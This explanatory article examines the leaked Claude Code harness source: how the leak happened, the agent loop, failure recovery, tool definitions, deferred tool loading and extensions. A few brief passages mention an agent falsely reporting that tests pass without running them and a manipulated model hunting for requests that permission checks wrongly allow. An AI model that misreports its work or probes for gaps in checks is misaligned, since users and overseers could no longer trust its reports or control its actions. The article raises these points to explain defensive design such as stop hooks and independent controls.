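# What the leaked Claude Code source revealed about Anthropic's agent harness design

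## What leaked, what a harness is, and how far the readings can be trusted

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. A user types a request into a terminal window, and the program reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and reports back. Anthropic first released it on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available that May, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed AI agents and their safety features. The source code was not public until 31 March 2026, when Anthropic published it by mistake. A routine update included a debugging file from which anyone could recover about 512,000 lines of TypeScript, a variant of the JavaScript programming language.

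Those lines make up the harness, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act. The model stayed on Anthropic's servers, so the leak did not show how Claude itself works. It did give outsiders a chance to see which parts of an agent's behaviour come from ordinary code in a very successful product (VentureBeat (2026) put its annualised revenue at $2.5 billion).

### Harness and model

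A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but another program, the harness, has to run it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. Anthropic's glossary likewise calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it, according to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026).

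"Everything except the model" takes in a great deal. De Macedo wanted a definition that could also rule things out, and proposed four conditions that a system has to meet while a task is running:

1. There is a loop in which the model reasons, acts and receives the result.
2. There are tools through which the model can inspect and change something outside itself.
3. Something manages which text enters and leaves the model's view.
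4. There is at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience.

Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without tools it cannot read or change the project. The fourth condition matters most because without it an agent can report that failing tests pass, and nothing in the system will catch the false report.

These definitions differ slightly. Barbaste and colleagues count Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines that never trims its history, as a harness, but it would not meet a strict reading of de Macedo's third condition. Claude Code qualifies under both definitions. It has all seven subsystems that Barbaste and colleagues identify in a harness: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and extensions that users can add.

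A harness is a finished program that a developer works inside, while an agent framework such as LangChain is a library that a developer imports to build an agent. People often confuse the two. The distinction has become less clear since Anthropic began offering Claude Code's underlying components as a library, but it still applies to the program that leaked.

The word "harness" also has an older use in testing. The harness for SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software bugs and feature requests, wraps a complete agent, runs it against a set of tasks and scores the results. An agent harness wraps only the model, and it acts during the task instead of grading the work afterwards.

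### One small task and the terms it needs

*Dive into Claude Code* by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) uses the example of a user who asks for help with a failing test in auth.test.ts. The harness sends the model one long text containing the system prompt (Anthropic's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model processes this text as tokens, fragments that average about four characters in English. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. VILA-Lab's project page for the study lists a window of about 200,000 tokens for older Claude models and 1 million for the Claude 4.6 series, which was current when the code leaked.

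The model doesn't yet have the contents of auth.test.ts, so a sensible first reply is a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here, the tool is the file reader and the input is the file's location. The harness checks whether the call is allowed, reads the file, adds the contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The model might then request to run the test, make an edit and run the test again. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness normally ends the loop and the user sees the reply.

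The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. That would be slow and expensive without the prompt cache, which stores the results of processing the unchanged beginning of the text. According to VILA-Lab, writing to the cache costs 125% of the normal input rate, reading from it costs 10%, and an entry expires after five minutes by default.

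If ten calls in quick succession share the same 20,000-token opening, Anthropic's servers process 200,000 tokens at full price without the cache. With it, the first call costs the same as 25,000 full-price tokens and each of the other nine the same as 2,000. The total is equivalent to 43,000 tokens, a little over a fifth of the uncached cost. The saving lasts only while the opening stays identical, because a change near the top invalidates the cache for everything after it. Barbaste and colleagues found that the order of Claude Code's system prompt reflects cache costs as much as logic.

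A long task will also fill the context window. The harness then has to shorten the history, a step that engineers call compaction.

### How the source got out

Developers can install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Before publishing a closed-source program there, a company usually runs a bundler, which merges the source files and compresses them into code that a computer can run but a person can barely read. A source map undoes this by linking each piece of the compressed code to its original file and line, so that engineers can trace errors. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares it to a translation key.

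Anthropic shipped version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its 59.8 MB source map still in the package. Accounts differ on what the file exposed. The security company Trend Micro reports that the map contained the complete source text in a field named sourcesContent. InfoQ (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* describe a pointer to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download. In both accounts, the code could be obtained without a break-in. Both can be true, and Trend Micro also mentions a publicly accessible storage bucket.

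Chaofan Shou, whom VentureBeat identifies as an intern at Solayer Labs, had announced the find on X with a download link by 4:23 am Eastern time on 31 March. Copies spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the version, and The Hacker News (2026) soon found it unavailable for download.

Anthropic told reporters that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is a fair account of the cause, but some details are less clear. InfoQ pointed to Bun, the software that Anthropic uses to build and run Claude Code, which generates source maps unless a developer turns them off. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said the leak was "not related to bun", according to the blogger huizhou92. Cherny blamed a manual step in the release process, and ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* adds that Cherny's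 team had already improved the automation. Perhaps Bun generated the file by default and the manual step led to its release, though Cherny did not say this. Roy Paz of LayerX Security, an outside researcher, guessed that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, the month of the tool's first release. People could see how the tool worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems until Anthropic took the code down.

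### What was not in the file

The leak did not include the model's weights, the numbers that store what Claude learned in training. Both Nolan and Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* report this. Someone with all 512,000 lines of code would still need a model to connect them to.

Anthropic also said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. This claim comes from the company itself, but it fits with the package being a program that Anthropic meant the public to download.

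The server-side code was also missing, which is the most awkward gap for a reader of the source. The package contained the part of Claude Code that runs on the user's machine. A reader can see what that part sends to Anthropic's servers and what it does with the response, but not how the servers produce the response. Paz still worried that the visible code might reveal details, such as those of internal interfaces, that could help someone work around safeguards.

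### Who read the code, and how

Thousands of developers went through the source in the first days, and most of what they published was blog posts. Two longer studies are more reliable.

Liu and colleagues published their paper on 14 April 2026, two weeks after the leak, based on 1,884 files from version 2.1.88. For each part of the program, they looked for design choices that other agents had made differently, then traced Claude Code's choice to specific files and functions. They graded their evidence in three tiers. Claims that cite specific code are the strongest. Claims from Anthropic's documentation come second, because they establish what the company intended, which the code may not match. Inferences from patterns in the code and claims taken from community analyses are the weakest, and Liu and colleagues hedge them. They compared Claude Code with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant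 that people use through messaging apps. They have kept revising the project page, which now also includes a third agent, Hermes-Agent, in the comparison.

In a study dated July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues examined the source of eleven harnesses, including those of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and divided each into the same seven subsystems. Eight of the eleven had appeared in an April edition, so they could compare versions three months apart, but they had no newer source for Claude Code. They were still using the March snapshot, although the released program had reached version 2.1.206 by July. They call the Claude Code analysis the "weakest link on reproducibility" because anyone can download the other ten systems from public repositories.

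Both groups read the code without measuring it in use, so they can describe how Claude Code is built but not how fast it is or how often a given branch runs. Because they read the same leaked version, their agreement is good evidence about that version but weak evidence about the current one.

### What weakens the readings

The most obvious problem is the snapshot's age. By December 2026 it was eight months old, and Anthropic had been shipping updates throughout. Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three of their own April observations by July, and they now separate inventory claims, which they date, from structural claims, which they expect to last. This distinction is sensible because the number of tools has probably changed since version 2.1.88, while the permission check between the model's request and the command is much more likely to remain.

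Feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off, cause a subtler problem. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), a technical blog post by bits-bytes-nn, describes two kinds in Claude Code. The first kind takes effect when Anthropic builds the program. The bundler leaves out any code whose flag is off, which is how Anthropic keeps its internal version separate from the one it gives to customers. The second kind gets its setting from a server, so Anthropic can change it at any time without an update.

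The recovered source contains the code behind both sorts, so a reader can find a finished feature and still not know whether any customer ever had it. Liu and colleagues give the example of the auto-mode classifier, a separate model call that judges whether an action may run without asking the user. The classifier is absent from builds where its flag is off. They also say that readers cannot confirm from source code what the designers intended, which flags are on in production, or how common a behaviour is. Axios reported dozens of flags for capabilities that looked finished but had not shipped, but noted that one of its examples, remote control from a phone, was already available.

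The accounts also disagree about the size of the source. Liu and colleagues report 1,884 files, *Code Archaeology*, a website about the source, reports 1,902, and bits-bytes-nn reports more than 4,600. The last figure is most likely so large because a source map for a bundled program also covers the outside libraries bundled with it. Most accounts give 512,000 lines, but Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* gives 600,000.

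Martin's early Slashdot summary, *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps*, put the number of tools at about 40. Barbaste and colleagues count 43, and Liu and colleagues count up to 54. The reason for the different counts is clearer here, because the program has no fixed list of tools. It assembles one from the user's settings, the build, the operating system and the flags. In its simplest mode, the model gets just three tools, one each for running commands, reading files and editing files.

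Counts of layers depend even more on who is counting, so they mean little without the rule used to count. Liu and colleagues find seven layers of safety in Claude Code, the first of which removes forbidden tools before the model sees them. Barbaste and colleagues describe three: user-supplied checks, the classifier and the approval dialog. There are five, six or seven permission modes (session-wide settings for how much the agent may do without asking), depending on whether one includes a mode behind a flag and another that only the program itself uses.

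Many of the analysts used AI, which is understandable with half a million lines to read in a week. The blogger AkitaOnRails (2026) began a post about the leak in Claude Code itself, reached the usage limit, and finished it in Codex, OpenAI's rival tool. Barbaste and colleagues disclose that they used Claude for both analysis and drafting. But a language model can confidently misdescribe a function, and bloggers in a hurry copy from one another, so ten posts that make the same claim may all rest on one reading of the code. A claim that names the file and the function is easier to trust because anyone with a copy of the source can check it.

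## The agent loop: what the model decides and what the code does

The agent loop is one of the easier parts of Claude Code to check, because readers of the source all point to the same function, queryLoop in the file query.ts. The file runs to about 1,730 lines, most of which deal with things going wrong. A simplified version of the loop is much shorter:

```
queryLoop(settings, messages):
    state = messages + recovery counters
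    repeat:
        view  = messages since the last compaction
        view  = shorten(view) if it is too long
        reply = call_model(system_prompt, view, tools)
        if something failed and a recovery rule applies:
            update state and try again
        if reply contains no tool calls:
            stop
        for each tool call in reply:
            if permitted: run it and keep the result
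            otherwise:    keep a refusal as the result
        add reply and results to messages
```

### Fixing the test, step by step

Liu and colleagues divide a turn into nine steps. A turn here means everything between the user's message and the final answer, and a pass means one trip around the loop. If the user types "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts", the first pass could go like this:

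1. The function unpacks the settings that stay fixed for the turn, including the system prompt, the choice of model and the permission check.
2. It creates one state object for everything that changes, such as the messages and the number of recovery attempts so far.
3. It collects the messages since the last compaction. In a new session there is only the user's request, to which the harness adds the date and any project instructions.
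4. It runs up to five shortening steps, which have little to do this early.
5. It calls the model, and the reply streams back. The model asks to run `npm test` to see the failure.
6. It passes the request to the code that runs tools, which finds the right tool and checks that the inputs are valid.
7. It checks permission. In the default mode the user has to approve this command, unless a permission rule already allows it.
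8. It runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
9. It checks whether to stop. The reply contained a tool call, so the loop goes back to step 3.

The model might read auth.test.ts and the code under test on the second pass, make an edit on the third, and rerun the test on the fourth. If the test passes, the fifth reply is probably a short explanation with no tool call, and the turn ends.

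queryLoop contains no plan for fixing a test. The model chooses the tools, the files, the edit and the moment to finish. The code controls what the model gets to see, whether each call runs, and what happens after an error. The split isn't perfectly clean, since what the model sees affects what it chooses. For example, Claude Code stores the project's git status (a list of changed files) and reuses it, so the model may still be looking at the old status after an edit.

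This is the ReAct (reasoning and acting) pattern. Other agents leave more decisions to code. Liu and colleagues mention LangGraph, where the developer draws a graph of permitted steps, and Devin, which maintains an explicit plan. Some research systems explore several sequences of actions before committing to one. Claude Code's loop follows a single sequence without backtracking, which keeps it simple and fast. If the first edit was wrong, the model has to detect the mistake from the test output and fix it.

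Liu and colleagues also see a security benefit. The model can only send requests, so even a manipulated model can't switch off checks that run in separate code. However, it can still look for requests that the checks wrongly allow.

### One loop for every version

People can use Claude Code in an interactive terminal, in scripts through the command `claude -p`, inside a code editor, or from their own programs through Anthropic's Agent SDK. All of these run `queryLoop`, an async generator, which means it produces events one at a time as it works. The terminal displays those events, and the SDK passes them to the developer's program.

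Claude Code uses the same agent loop in every setting, so a fix to the loop reaches every version at once, and a script gets the same recovery rules as a person at a terminal. However, Anthropic has less freedom to tune the loop for each setting than developers of other products, which have a separate engine for each one.

### QueryEngine is not the brain

Several early write-ups treated a different file, QueryEngine.ts, as the main one. WaveSpeed's *Claude Code architecture Deep Dive* calls it "the Real Brain of Claude Code" and puts it at 46,000 lines. Liu and colleagues list the file at 47 KB, and the online guide *QueryEngine* counts 1,296 lines, so WaveSpeed most likely mistook kilobytes for thousands of lines. It seems to have made the same mistake with the basic tool definition, which it puts at around 29,000 lines. That file is 30 KB, or 792 lines by the count in the blog post *Inside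 Claude Code's Source Code*.

QueryEngine manages one conversation for scripts and SDK programs, including the message history, the running cost and a cache of files already read. When a new message arrives, QueryEngine prepares it and passes it to query(), a wrapper around queryLoop. The interactive terminal keeps track of its own conversation and calls query() directly, so the version of Claude Code that most people picture doesn't use QueryEngine. The *QueryEngine* guide gets QueryEngine's size right but overstates its role by calling it "The Brain of Claude Code".

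*Query Engine Deep Dive*, another guide to the source, also says the terminal bypasses QueryEngine, but says it goes through a helper function called ask(). The code in the *QueryEngine* guide shows ask() creating a QueryEngine, so this detail looks wrong. A comment in the file also mentions moving the terminal onto QueryEngine "in a future phase", which Anthropic may have done since version 2.1.88.

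### What happens when a call fails

Most of the extra code in query.ts exists because model calls fail in several different ways. The main recovery rules each have a limit:

| Problem | What the harness does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The reply hits the output limit | Retries with a higher limit, then asks the model to continue | One increase, then three requests to continue |
| The conversation is too long for the model | Tries a condensed view of old messages, then a summary | One such emergency summary per turn |
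| Anthropic's servers are overloaded | Retries, then switches to a fallback model if there is one | Switches after three overload errors in a row |
| The reply stops arriving | Cancels the call and retries | 90 seconds of silence |

*Inside Claude Code's Source Code* gives the output limits as 8,000 tokens by default and 64,000 after the increase. If 64,000 isn't enough, the harness sends the model a message that begins "Output token limit hit. Resume directly — no apology, no recap." Skipping the apology and recap leaves more tokens for the rest of the response.

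When a conversation gets too long, the harness holds back the error while it tries to recover. If the condensed view and the emergency summary (called "reactive compaction" in the source) both fail, the user sees the error and the turn ends. After a switch to another model, the harness marks half-finished messages as removed and strips out signed reasoning that only the first model can use.

According to the *QueryEngine* guide, background jobs such as writing a session title are not retried after an overload error, because thousands of retries would make an overload worse. A mode for unattended sessions retries indefinitely, waiting up to five minutes between attempts.

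Two of these rules may have been inactive for some users, because reactive compaction was behind a build flag and Anthropic could turn the higher output limit on or off from its servers.

### How the loop stops

Besides the usual ending, a reply without a tool call, Liu and colleagues list four ways out:

- The loop reaches a limit on the number of passes. The setting is called maxTurns, although it counts passes.
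- The conversation is still too long after the recovery attempts.
- A hook, which is the user's own code running at a fixed point, tells the loop to stop after a tool call.
- The user or the surrounding program cancels the turn.

*Inside Claude Code's Source Code* counts 11 exit conditions, and a Rust version of the loop documented on docs.rs also has 11. Most of the extra conditions come from dividing the same exits more finely. For example, the Rust version distinguishes a cancellation during the model's reply from one during a tool call, and it lists image errors and an exhausted token budget separately. The order of the checks matters when several conditions apply at once. According to the guide *Stop Conditions*, the loop checks for a cancellation first and the pass limit last.

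Even ending the loop normally takes a lot of code. Going by the line numbers in *The Agentic Loop*, the branch for replies without tool calls is almost 300 lines long, compared with about 210 for calling the model and reading its reply. A reply without tool calls may mean the model has finished, but it may also be a cut-off answer or an error message.

If the model writes that the test now passes, the loop stops, even if the model never ran the test. To guard against this, a user can add a stop hook, which runs when the model tries to finish and can make it continue working. The harness records that a stop hook has intervened, so that later passes can avoid blocking the model endlessly. Hermes, an open-source agent, has a similar guard built in. Barbaste and colleagues report that it rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code during the turn without producing new evidence that the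 code works.

### No detector for going in circles

An agent can also fail to stop. The model might make an edit, run the test, see the same failure, and make nearly the same edit again. Every pass contains a valid tool call, so queryLoop continues. Compaction can prolong the problem by freeing context space for more attempts.

Barbaste and colleagues list Claude Code's stuck detection as "None (manual)", so someone has to notice that the agent is stuck and interrupt it. Other sources describe narrower protections. 01.me (2026) lists circuit breakers and "death-spiral protection", and *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* describes a rule that automatically rejects a tool once the user has refused it five times in a row. The loop also skips the stop hooks after an API error, which might otherwise send it back into the same error. None of these would catch an agent that keeps making permitted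 but useless edits to auth.test.ts. A pass limit would eventually end the turn, but it would also cut off a long task that was going well.

Google's Gemini CLI has a general loop detector. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool call and each chunk of text, and stops after five identical calls or ten identical chunks. This check misses near-repeats because changing one character changes the hash. So after thirty passes on the same request, Gemini CLI also asks a language model at intervals whether the agent is stuck. By default, it also has a hard limit of 100 passes.

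OpenAI's Codex had no stuck detector either, and the developers of Pi, a minimal agent, left one out on purpose. Barbaste and colleagues didn't measure how often any of these agents get stuck, so it's hard to say how much the omission matters. It probably matters most when a script runs the agent and nobody is watching the terminal.

### Where the 1.6% comes from

The most widely repeated number about the leak is that AI decision logic makes up 1.6% of Claude Code and infrastructure the other 98.4%. It comes from the paper by Liu and colleagues, who credit it to "community analysis of the extracted source" without a citation, a list of files or a definition of decision logic. Under their own grading system, community analysis belongs in the weakest tier of evidence.

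The caution soon disappeared. Liu and colleagues' project page states the 1.6% as fact, and Greyling based the title of *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI* on it.

It's unclear which lines the original analyst counted. 1.6% of 512,000 lines is about 8,200, but the loop file and QueryEngine.ts together have only 3,026, or 0.6%, so the analyst must have included over 5,000 lines from elsewhere. *Mapping Claude Code*, from James' Growth Diary, instead attributes about 5% of the code to model interaction and 95% to the harness. That 5% would be roughly 25,600 lines, about three times the original analyst's count.

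I'd be wary of any percentage for how much of this code is "AI decision logic", however careful the count, because the decisions come from the model.

The supposed infrastructure includes some model calls, such as those for the auto-mode classifier and compaction summaries. It also includes the terminal interface, where one screen file, REPL.tsx, has 5,005 lines, more than the loop file and QueryEngine.ts combined. Adding code to the interface would lower the "AI share" even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

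The file with the agent loop is about 0.3% of the source, and most of the rest does other jobs. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may gain more reliability from infrastructure than from planning code. They may be right, but testing this would require removing parts of the harness and seeing what got worse, not just counting lines. Mini-SWE-Agent has respectable reported scores with roughly 100 lines of code, which is a reason not to assume they are right without that test.

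### Is the code any good?

Critics of the code singled out a function of 3,167 lines. It can't be the agent loop, because the loop is in query.ts, and that whole file is little more than half as long. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* (2026) sets the function beside a December 2025 post in which Boris Cherny said that Claude Code had written all of Cherny's contributions to the product over the previous thirty days, some 40,000 added lines, implying that AI wrote the function too. That's possible, but the post doesn't show who or what wrote the function, or when.

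*Inside Claude Code's Source Code* describes REPL.tsx as one enormous interface component that is "functionally untestable in isolation". It contains 227 calls to React hooks, the functions through which such a component stores data and reacts to changes (they are unrelated to Claude Code's own hooks). The post also reports 61 files with comments about circular imports, where two files each depend on the other and developers need workarounds to load them.

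The same post also praises the loop, the way tools run and the parsing of shell commands, and argues that every fast-moving company has a codebase like this. The product works, and many developers rely on it every day. Pandey, in *Claude Code's Source Code Exposed*, admired the code even more and saw in it the work of engineers who had been woken at 3 am by production failures.

These verdicts mostly concern different code, so they conflict less than they seem to. The long recovery branches in query.ts handle failures that users would otherwise run into. Circular imports and a 5,005-line component make later changes riskier without protecting anyone. Other companies have the same problem, but that doesn't make it harmless. We can't tell from the leak how much harm it does, because the source map contains no record of past bugs or of how long changes took.

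The 4,683-line startup file, main.tsx, is a harder case. Its comments show that the developers arranged it to start slow jobs while about 135 milliseconds of other code was still loading. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* accepts that the aim was a faster start, but argues that loading each command's code only when someone runs that command would have achieved the same and kept the file readable.

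## Tools: how they are defined, offered to the model and run

Mini-SWE-Agent gives its model a single tool, which passes commands to a shell. Claude Code has a separate tool for each kind of action, and each tool has its own rules about inputs, permissions and timing.

### What a tool definition contains

Developers at Anthropic create each tool through a function called buildTool(), which fills in a default for anything they leave out. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* and *Tool Execution Orchestration*, a chapter of an online guide to the source, describe these main parts:

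| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Name and description | Help the model choose a tool |
| Input schema | Lists the inputs and their types |
| Input validation | Catches bad values, such as an invalid file path |
| Permission check | Applies rules specific to the tool |
| isReadOnly | Marks calls that change nothing, which get lighter permission checks |
| isConcurrencySafe | Marks calls that may run alongside others |
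| maxResultSizeChars | Sets the size above which the harness saves a result to disk and gives the model a preview |
| interruptBehavior | Decides whether a running call stops when the user interrupts |

A tool definition also includes functions that display the call in the terminal. Claude Code sends the model only the name, description and input schema, and the rest is ordinary code on the user's machine.

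The harness checks inputs against the schema because models sometimes get them wrong, for example by sending a single string where the tool needs a list. It rejects such a call and returns an error, and the model can correct the call on the next pass.

A tool call can match the schema and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a due date field that accepts any text, so the model has to guess the format. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%.

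By default, isConcurrencySafe is false, so a tool runs alone if its developer forgets to set it. This may be slow but does no harm. With the opposite default, a forgotten setting could let two calls change the same file at once, a bug that is hard to reproduce because it depends on timing. The harness also treats a call as unsafe to run concurrently if its inputs don't match the schema or if the safety check crashes.

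Whether a tool call can run in parallel with others can depend on its inputs. The code in *Tool Execution Orchestration* shows that calls to Bash, the shell tool, can run in parallel if the command is read-only, such as `ls` or `git log`. `git checkout` has to run alone because it can replace files that another call is reading. Another guide, *Tool Dispatch*, instead lists Bash as unsafe for parallel use.

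### How the harness assembles the tool list

The function assembleToolPool() decides which tools the model can use. Some come from MCP servers, programs that offer outside tools and data through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Liu and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. **List the built-in tools.** There are 19 that every build includes and up to 35 more that depend on feature flags, the user's environment and whether the user works at Anthropic.
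2. **Filter by mode.** The harness removes tools that don't belong in the current mode, then asks each remaining tool whether it is available.
3. **Remove denied tools.** If the user has banned a tool completely, the model never sees it and doesn't waste a call on it.
4. **Add MCP tools.** These go through the same ban list first.
5. **Remove duplicates.** If two tools have the same name, the built-in one wins.

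Duplicates should be rare, since MCP tools normally have long names such as `mcp__github__create_issue`. The last step still matters for safety, because it stops an outside server from replacing the built-in file reader with a tool of the same name.

The harness also sorts built-in and MCP tools separately. If they shared one alphabetical list, connecting a new server could insert tools among the built-in ones and invalidate the prompt cache from that point on.

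Liu and colleagues' figure of 54 tools is the maximum from the first step, 19 plus 35. An outside customer would never see all 54, because some are only for Anthropic's staff. The source has 42 tool folders, some of which must hold more than one tool. That folder count may explain why so many accounts, including *Inside Claude Code*, give the total as "more than 40". *Tool Catalog* gives it as "43+" and lists ten experimental tools separately, including a web browser and a terminal recorder.

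### Showing the model a name first

Tool definitions take up space in the context window on every call. *How Tool Search Defers Tools to Save Tokens*, a Substack article, puts a single MCP tool definition at 200 to 800 tokens. Three servers with 50 tools each could use 60,000 tokens before the user types anything.

Claude Code uses deferred loading, which gives the model the full definitions of a few tools and only the names of the rest. *Claude Code defers most of its tool surface behind a search* (2026) lists seven that load in full: Read, Edit, Write, Bash, Agent (which starts a subagent), Skill and ToolSearch.

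Claude Code defers MCP tools by default, along with many built-in ones. *读 Claude Code 源码* (2026), a Chinese post that quotes the source comments, and *Deferred Tool Loading in Claude Code* together name at least ten deferred built-in tools, including those for web search, notebook editing, to-do lists and scheduled jobs. The Substack article's claim that few built-in tools use deferral therefore looks like an underestimate.

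Suppose a user has connected GitHub, Slack and Jira, and asks Claude to file a GitHub issue:

1. The model sees the name `mcp__github__create_issue`, but not the inputs the tool needs.
2. It calls ToolSearch with the exact name or with keywords such as "github create issue".
3. ToolSearch returns references to the best matches, five at most by default.
4. Anthropic's servers replace each reference with the tool's full definition.
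5. The model calls the tool on the next pass.

The definition then stays available for the rest of the conversation, even after compaction, because the harness keeps a list of the tools the model has found. If the model skips the search and guesses a tool's inputs wrongly, the error message includes a reminder to use ToolSearch first.

The search ranks tools by matching keywords, without embeddings or an extra model call. An MCP tool gets 12 points for each search word that exactly matches part of its name and 2 for each one that appears in its description. For the search "slack send", Slack's send_message tool gets 24 points from its name, while a tool for listing Slack channels and one for sending email get 12 each.

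Tool search doesn't work everywhere. The Substack article reports that the harness treats Anthropic's small Haiku models as unable to use it, and that some companies' proxy servers rejected the references. When it's unclear whether tool search will work, the harness loads every definition, which wastes tokens but doesn't hide a tool the model needs.

### How much this saves

The Substack article has the most detailed estimate for Claude Code: with 147 MCP tools, deferral cuts the definitions from about 90,000 tokens per call to 15,000, saving 1.5 million tokens over 20 calls. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The article's subtitle claims a 95% saving, but these figures give 83%.

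The estimate of 1.5 million tokens also doesn't account for prompt caching. At cache prices, writing 75,000 tokens once and reading them 19 times costs the same as about 236,000 full-price tokens. If the cache stays active, the financial saving is about a sixth of what the estimate implies. Caching doesn't change the saving in space that the article describes, because cached tokens still count towards the context window. The 75,000 tokens would fill more than a third of a 200,000-token window.

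Anthropic also offers tool search to outside developers, so its article on the feature is a good check on what people inferred from the leaked code. Anthropic confirms there that saving context was a main goal, and reports that tool definitions had reached 134,000 tokens in one internal case. In its example with more than 50 MCP tools, tool search cut the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but its figures give nearly 89%.

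The article also cites accuracy, a reason that is much harder to see in the source. Models often choose the wrong tool when several have similar names, and a shorter list helps. On Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less, perhaps because it already handled long lists better. The tests used the developer platform, so the gains in Claude Code could differ.

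The feature adds a model call whenever the model needs a new tool. Anthropic says it is less useful when there are fewer than ten tools or when a session uses all of them, and recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. Claude Code keeps seven loaded, which is close to the recommended number.

Barbaste and colleagues note that Anthropic's guidance also favours a few well-chosen tools over many. Claude Code can have up to 54, but deferral keeps the model's initial list short.

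### Running several tools at once

The model can put several tool calls in one reply. Suppose it has already read auth.ts and found the bug behind the failing test. It now wants to fix auth.ts, look at three related files and run the tests:

| Call, in the model's order | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Read session.ts | As soon as the call arrives |
| Read token.ts | As soon as the call arrives |
| Read user.ts | As soon as the call arrives |
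| Edit auth.ts | When all three reads have finished |
| Run `npm test` | When the edit has finished |

StreamingToolExecutor, the part of the harness that normally runs tools, can start them before the model finishes its reply. For example, it can read session.ts while the model is still writing the edit. *Tool Dispatch* says this can save seconds per turn, but gives no measurements.

A tool call can start if no other call is running, or if it and all the running calls are safe to run in parallel. The three reads overlap, while the edit and the test each run alone. A fourth read requested after the edit would wait for the edit to finish, so it would return the edited version of the file.

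The reads may finish in any order, but the harness holds the results and returns them in the order the model made the calls. The user can still see progress messages immediately.

The model writes all five calls before it sees any of the results, so nothing in the three files can influence the edit. If the edit depended on those files, the model would need to read them on one pass and make the edit on the next. Running tools in parallel saves time only when the calls don't depend on each other's results.

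What happens after a failure depends on which tool failed:

- **A read fails.** The other calls continue, and the model gets an error for the missing file.
- **The edit fails.** Only shell errors cancel other calls, so `npm test` should still run, on the unfixed code. The model then gets an edit error and a test result that says nothing about its fix.
- **A shell command fails.** The harness cancels the other calls that are still running or waiting, and the model gets an error message for each. In this example `npm test` is last, so there is nothing left to cancel.

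Shell commands get special treatment because they often depend on each other. If `mkdir` can't create a folder, a command that copies files into it will fail too. When a shell command fails, the harness cancels the other calls but continues the turn, so the model can read the errors and try something else.

An older-style fallback waits for the complete reply, then groups the calls into batches. In this example, it would make three batches: the reads, the edit and the test. By default, it runs at most ten calls at a time.

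A yes-or-no safety setting is easy to get right, but it makes some calls wait unnecessarily. Editing auth.ts wouldn't affect a read of user.ts, yet Claude Code won't run them together. Barbaste and colleagues describe more precise approaches in other agents. OpenHands can lock individual files, so only calls using the same file wait, and Pi queues edits separately for each file. These agents can run more calls at once, but a tool that doesn't declare everything it touches could cause the conflicts that Claude Code avoids. Claude Code's approach seems reasonable for a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, since it's hard to predict which files a command will change.

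### Four ways to extend Claude Code

Users can add their own features through MCP servers, skills, hooks and plugins. Liu and colleagues compare them by what they add and how much context they use:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Context use |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | New tools and data from an outside service | High, because of the tool definitions |
| Skill | Written instructions for a particular kind of task | Low, since only a short description loads at first |
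| Hook | The user's own code, run at a fixed point | None, unless the hook adds text |
| Plugin | A package that can include the other three | Medium, depending on the contents |

A team fixing auth.test.ts might use an MCP server to look up test accounts in a database and a skill to explain its testing conventions. A hook could run a code formatter after every edit. The team could put all three in a plugin so a new colleague only has to install one package.

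A skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md. When the model decides to use the skill, the harness adds the file's full instructions to the conversation. The file can also give the skill access to extra tools, or specify a different model or a separate context to run it in.

Hooks can run at 27 points, including at the start of a session, just before compaction and at the end of a tool call. A hook can be a shell command, a web request, a prompt for a language model or an agent that verifies something. Some hooks can change permission decisions. After an MCP call, a hook can rewrite the result before the model sees it, but after a built-in tool runs, it can only add information.

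Some agent frameworks have just one extension mechanism, where every extension is another tool. Liu and colleagues argue that a single mechanism would waste context. A formatter that runs after every edit doesn't need to appear in the prompt, but as a tool it would need a definition, and the model would have to call it each time. Still, four mechanisms are a lot to learn, and a developer may not know which to choose.

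This is a good argument against making everything a tool, but it is weaker against Pi, the minimal agent, whose extensions are TypeScript programs that can respond to about 33 kinds of event. According to Barbaste and colleagues, these extensions can add tools, block calls and rewrite the whole context, and Pi's developers provide 78 examples, many of which recreate features built into other agents. So one mechanism can cover nearly the full range if its users are willing to program. Yet even Pi supports skills, probably because plain text is much easier to write than an extension.

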